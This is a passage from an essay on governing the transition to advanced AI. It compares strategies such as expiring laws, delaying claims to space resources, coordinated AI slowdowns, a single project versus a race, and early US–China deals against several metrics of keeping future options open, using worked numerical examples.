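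The third metric reverses this verdict when the law protects people who have little power. Suppose a ban on slavery expires every 20 years and has a 90% chance of renewal each time. The chance that it survives five renewals is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. A legislature can often repeal a permanent ban too, but only if a majority acts, while an expiring ban can lapse because of deadlock or a crowded calendar. The expiring ban scores higher on reversibility but gives the people it protects less security. It also does worse on effective freedom, because the only people who would gain from its lapse want to rule over others.

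MacAskill also suggests that a law could expire after computers have done a certain amount of work. If AI progress became very fast, the deadline would arrive sooner, which makes sense if people learn faster as well. But a protection that a legislature meant to last 20 years might run out within months.

### Leaving the stars unclaimed

In the same Forethought essay, MacAskill recommends delaying large-scale settlement of space and the extraction of its resources. The Sun produces about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth in sunlight. A country or company that captured much of it could turn a temporary technical lead into permanent dominance without fighting anyone. Almost all the resources that anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so whoever divides them up may determine most of what happens in the future.

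Countries could delay by banning large claims to space resources, requiring international approval for such claims, or agreeing on limits that begin only when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. New treaties could also allow travel beyond the solar system only for science unless countries agree otherwise. MacAskill expects the world to reject a delay, and he thinks whoever takes the resources first will probably keep them.

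A delay does better on the first four metrics than letting the first arrivals keep what they take. People could still choose to divide the stars equally, auction them, manage them together or leave some alone. The least powerful people would have some chance of a share. A country could lift a ban on claims far more easily than take back a distant star system from settlers who had lived there for a century.

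The fifth metric is less favourable. Someone may want above all to settle another world within their own lifetime, a reasonable wish that doesn't involve ruling anyone. A long delay would prevent this, so the test would not rank the two policies. The conflict shrinks if the rules allow small settlements and restrict only large claims. The main losers are then people who want to own a star, and someone has to decide whether that preference belongs on the list of reasonable metrics.

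The verdict also depends on how soon rapid expansion into space is likely. According to MacAskill, most of the governments and companies involved seem to think it extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. If they are right, a delay until 2050 would prevent almost no expansion and preserve almost no options, so the two policies would be nearly tied.

### Slowing down together, or behind one leader

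MacAskill also wants to slow an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve AI. This would postpone many decisions at once and give people more time to understand them. But if the United States slows down, China might not. He is still somewhat hopeful, because leaders on both sides have reason to fear very fast change, and each would probably notice if the other sped up. They could then respond over many rounds instead of staking everything on one.

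Company leaders took up the idea in September 2026. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* reported that Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower gains in capability so that companies had time to make their models safe. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI agreed. Amodei didn't want to halt training, and it was unclear whether competition law would let companies coordinate their pace. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026) reported that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, had signed a petition asking the US government to help pace automated AI development.

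An agreement would need a measure of speed, and here too a single metric can mislead. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared limit based on pretraining loss, which is lower when a model predicts text better after the first stage of training. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reported the reply from Anthropic's Jared Kaplan in December. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model, 0.876 against 0.902, but o3 scored higher on an index of capabilities, 149 against 137. The limit would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan would combine several measures, including capability tests, the speed of AI research and the findings of auditors inside the companies.

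If all the leading developers agreed to slow down together, they would probably leave more futures open in 2050 than if they carried on at full speed, because they would have more chances to catch a catastrophic mistake. The agreement would probably do better on the first four metrics. But it would still not dominate full-speed development, because any delay long enough to be useful will close some futures for people who cannot wait. For example, a patient who will die in five years without a new treatment may lose their only chance of one.

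MacAskill considers a strategy in which one country or project has a wide enough lead to slow down at the most dangerous moment. He warns that this creates a single very powerful entity, which raises the risk of autocracy. He finds the versions that keep power divided most promising. One country could lead with control shared among several of its companies, a coalition of democracies could lead together, or the whole world could run a joint project.

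Some invented numbers show how the choice between a single project and a race might turn out. Assume that three outcomes are possible.

| Outcome | Futures | Kinds | Ways of life open to the least powerful | Reversible decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Autocracy | 40 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Power stays divided | 100 | 10 | 4 | 50% |

Suppose the single project has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe, a 30% chance of ending in autocracy and a 65% chance of leaving power divided. Its average scores are 77 futures, 7.1 kinds, 2.6 ways of life and 32.5% of decisions. Suppose also that a race between several developers either ends in catastrophe or leaves power divided. The race then scores higher than the single project on futures if its risk of catastrophe is below 23%, on kinds if below 29%, and on the other two metrics if below 35%.

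The effective freedom ranking widens the gap between these thresholds. A monk who would live 90% as well under an autocracy should prefer the race only if its risk of catastrophe is below 8%. For a dissident whose life under an autocracy would be worth nothing, the threshold is 35%. The race dominates if the risk is below 8%, and the single project dominates if it is above 35%. In between, the two are unranked. Two people who accept all five metrics could therefore reach opposite verdicts just because one of them thinks a race is much more dangerous.

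MacAskill also describes a possible benefit of concentrating decision-making that none of these metrics would reveal. Suppose a future is good only if people get four major decisions right. If four separate groups each make one decision independently, with a 60% chance of getting it right, the chance that all four succeed is 0.6⁴, or about 13%. A single decision-maker who is equally likely to get everything right or everything wrong has a 50% chance, even though each decision is less likely to be right (50% rather than 60%). But he warns that people who try to put responsible leaders in charge may misjudge who is responsible, especially if they choose themselves.

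### Deals that waiting would destroy

Keeping options open usually means putting decisions off, but delay can rule out some agreements. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) describes agreements that are possible only while people don't know how things will turn out, just as homeowners can insure against a lightning strike only before it happens.

The main example is a deal between the United States and China. Suppose each has an even chance of gaining overwhelming power through AI, and the winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. Each government's utility is the base-10 logarithm of its resources, so going from 1 unit to 10 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. Racing then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0, or 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units. An equal split would give each side 5,000 units.

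At even odds, the two sides together need only 200 units to prefer a deal, which leaves 98% of the total to bargain over. If one side's chance of winning rises to 90%, that share falls to about 60%, and at 99% it is under 9%. Both sides would accept an equal split only if each side's chance of winning is between roughly 8% and 92%.

Waiting therefore reduces the expected surplus even if nobody expects the odds to move in a particular direction. Suppose news arriving next year will change the American chance from 50% to either 10% or 90%. Either way, the surplus drops from 98% to about 60%. Forethought proves that, in this model, the expected surplus never rises with time, whatever the starting odds.

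The result depends heavily on the date of measurement. On the day before signing, waiting seems to keep every option open, because the two governments can still sign the next day. By 2050 one of them may have won, which would end the option to share power. A deal probably leaves more kinds of options, since two systems would survive and people could compare them.

The effect on the least powerful people is less clear. Forethought's basic case for these deals is that they improve every signatory's prospects and harm nobody else. But if two governments divide most future resources between them, people in other countries could lose their chance of a share, though a race might leave them no better off. One suggested way to enforce the deal is a joint military force controlled by AI systems. A force strong enough to keep either great power from cheating could also be used to suppress anyone else's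 objections.

The governments could make the deal temporary, as the signatories of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty did by allowing for a review after 30 years. That would make the deal easier to reverse but also weaken it, because each side would have a reason to build up its strength before the renegotiation, and the stronger side could then demand better terms. A permanent deal avoids this problem only if both sides keep to it. A reader of Forethought's summary, *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?*, objected that powerful parties have often broken agreements once they could.

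Individuals could make early deals too. Someone who cares a lot about owning space resources could agree to receive more if governments let people own them privately and less if they don't. Two people could stake resources on a moral question and let a trusted AI system judge the answer later. Each party might gain by their own standards, but people can sell something before they understand its value. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people, struggling with very high inflation, sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a few insiders became extremely rich.

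The third metric would therefore count against unrestricted deals between individuals. Forethought suggests testing whether people understand a deal, cancelling deals that were clearly unwise when people made them, and limiting how much anyone can stake. If the limit were 10% of a person's future claim, the worst deal would still leave that person with 90%. The paper judges deals between great powers the most promising but also the hardest to achieve.

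### Verdicts that depend on forecasts

The table collects these judgements, which are reasoned guesses. Others could reasonably fill in some cells differently. A plus means the strategy probably does better than the alternative, and a minus means it probably does worse. A question mark means the answer depends on a disputed forecast, and "split" means reasonable preferences lead to different answers.

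| Strategy and alternative | Futures | Kinds | Least powerful | Reversible | Effective freedom | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build government capacity, or leave AI to the market | + | + | ? | + | ? | Better if governments stay accountable and costs stay small |
| Build capacity only, or add strict rules now | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | Depends on how soon serious danger arrives |
| Expiring or permanent grants of power | + | + | + | + | + | Better, if the holder does not control renewal |
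| Expiring or permanent protection for the weak | + | + | − | + | − | Unranked |
| Delay large claims in space, or let the first arrivals keep them | + | + | + | + | split | Unranked, but close to better if small settlements are allowed |
| Slow AI by agreement, or continue at full speed | + | + | + | + | split | Unranked |
| One leading project, or a race | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? | Depends on the risks of catastrophe and autocracy |
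| Early deal between great powers, or wait | ? | + | ? | ? | ? | Depends on the terms, the odds and enforcement |

Evidence about the speed of AI progress matters most for the choice between only building capacity and also adding strict rules now. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that in November 2026 the research group METR found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. The newsletter writer Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. He says that a simple extrapolation would have AI fully automating its own improvement in less than a year, though the estimates could be wrong or progress could hit a bottleneck.

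If he is right, institutions that take years to build may be ready too late, and the case for adding restrictions now is stronger. Great powers would also have less time to agree on a deal. But faster progress doesn't show whether one project would be safer than a race. That depends on how likely each is to end in catastrophe or autocracy, and we can't get those probabilities from a measurement of speed.

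Forecasts would do less to settle the argument about an agreed AI slowdown. Suppose everyone knew that full speed carried a 10% risk of catastrophe and would otherwise produce the patient's treatment in four years, while a slowdown would remove the risk but delay the treatment to eight. The patient, who has five years to live, would still be better off at full speed, and most healthy people would be better off with the slowdown.
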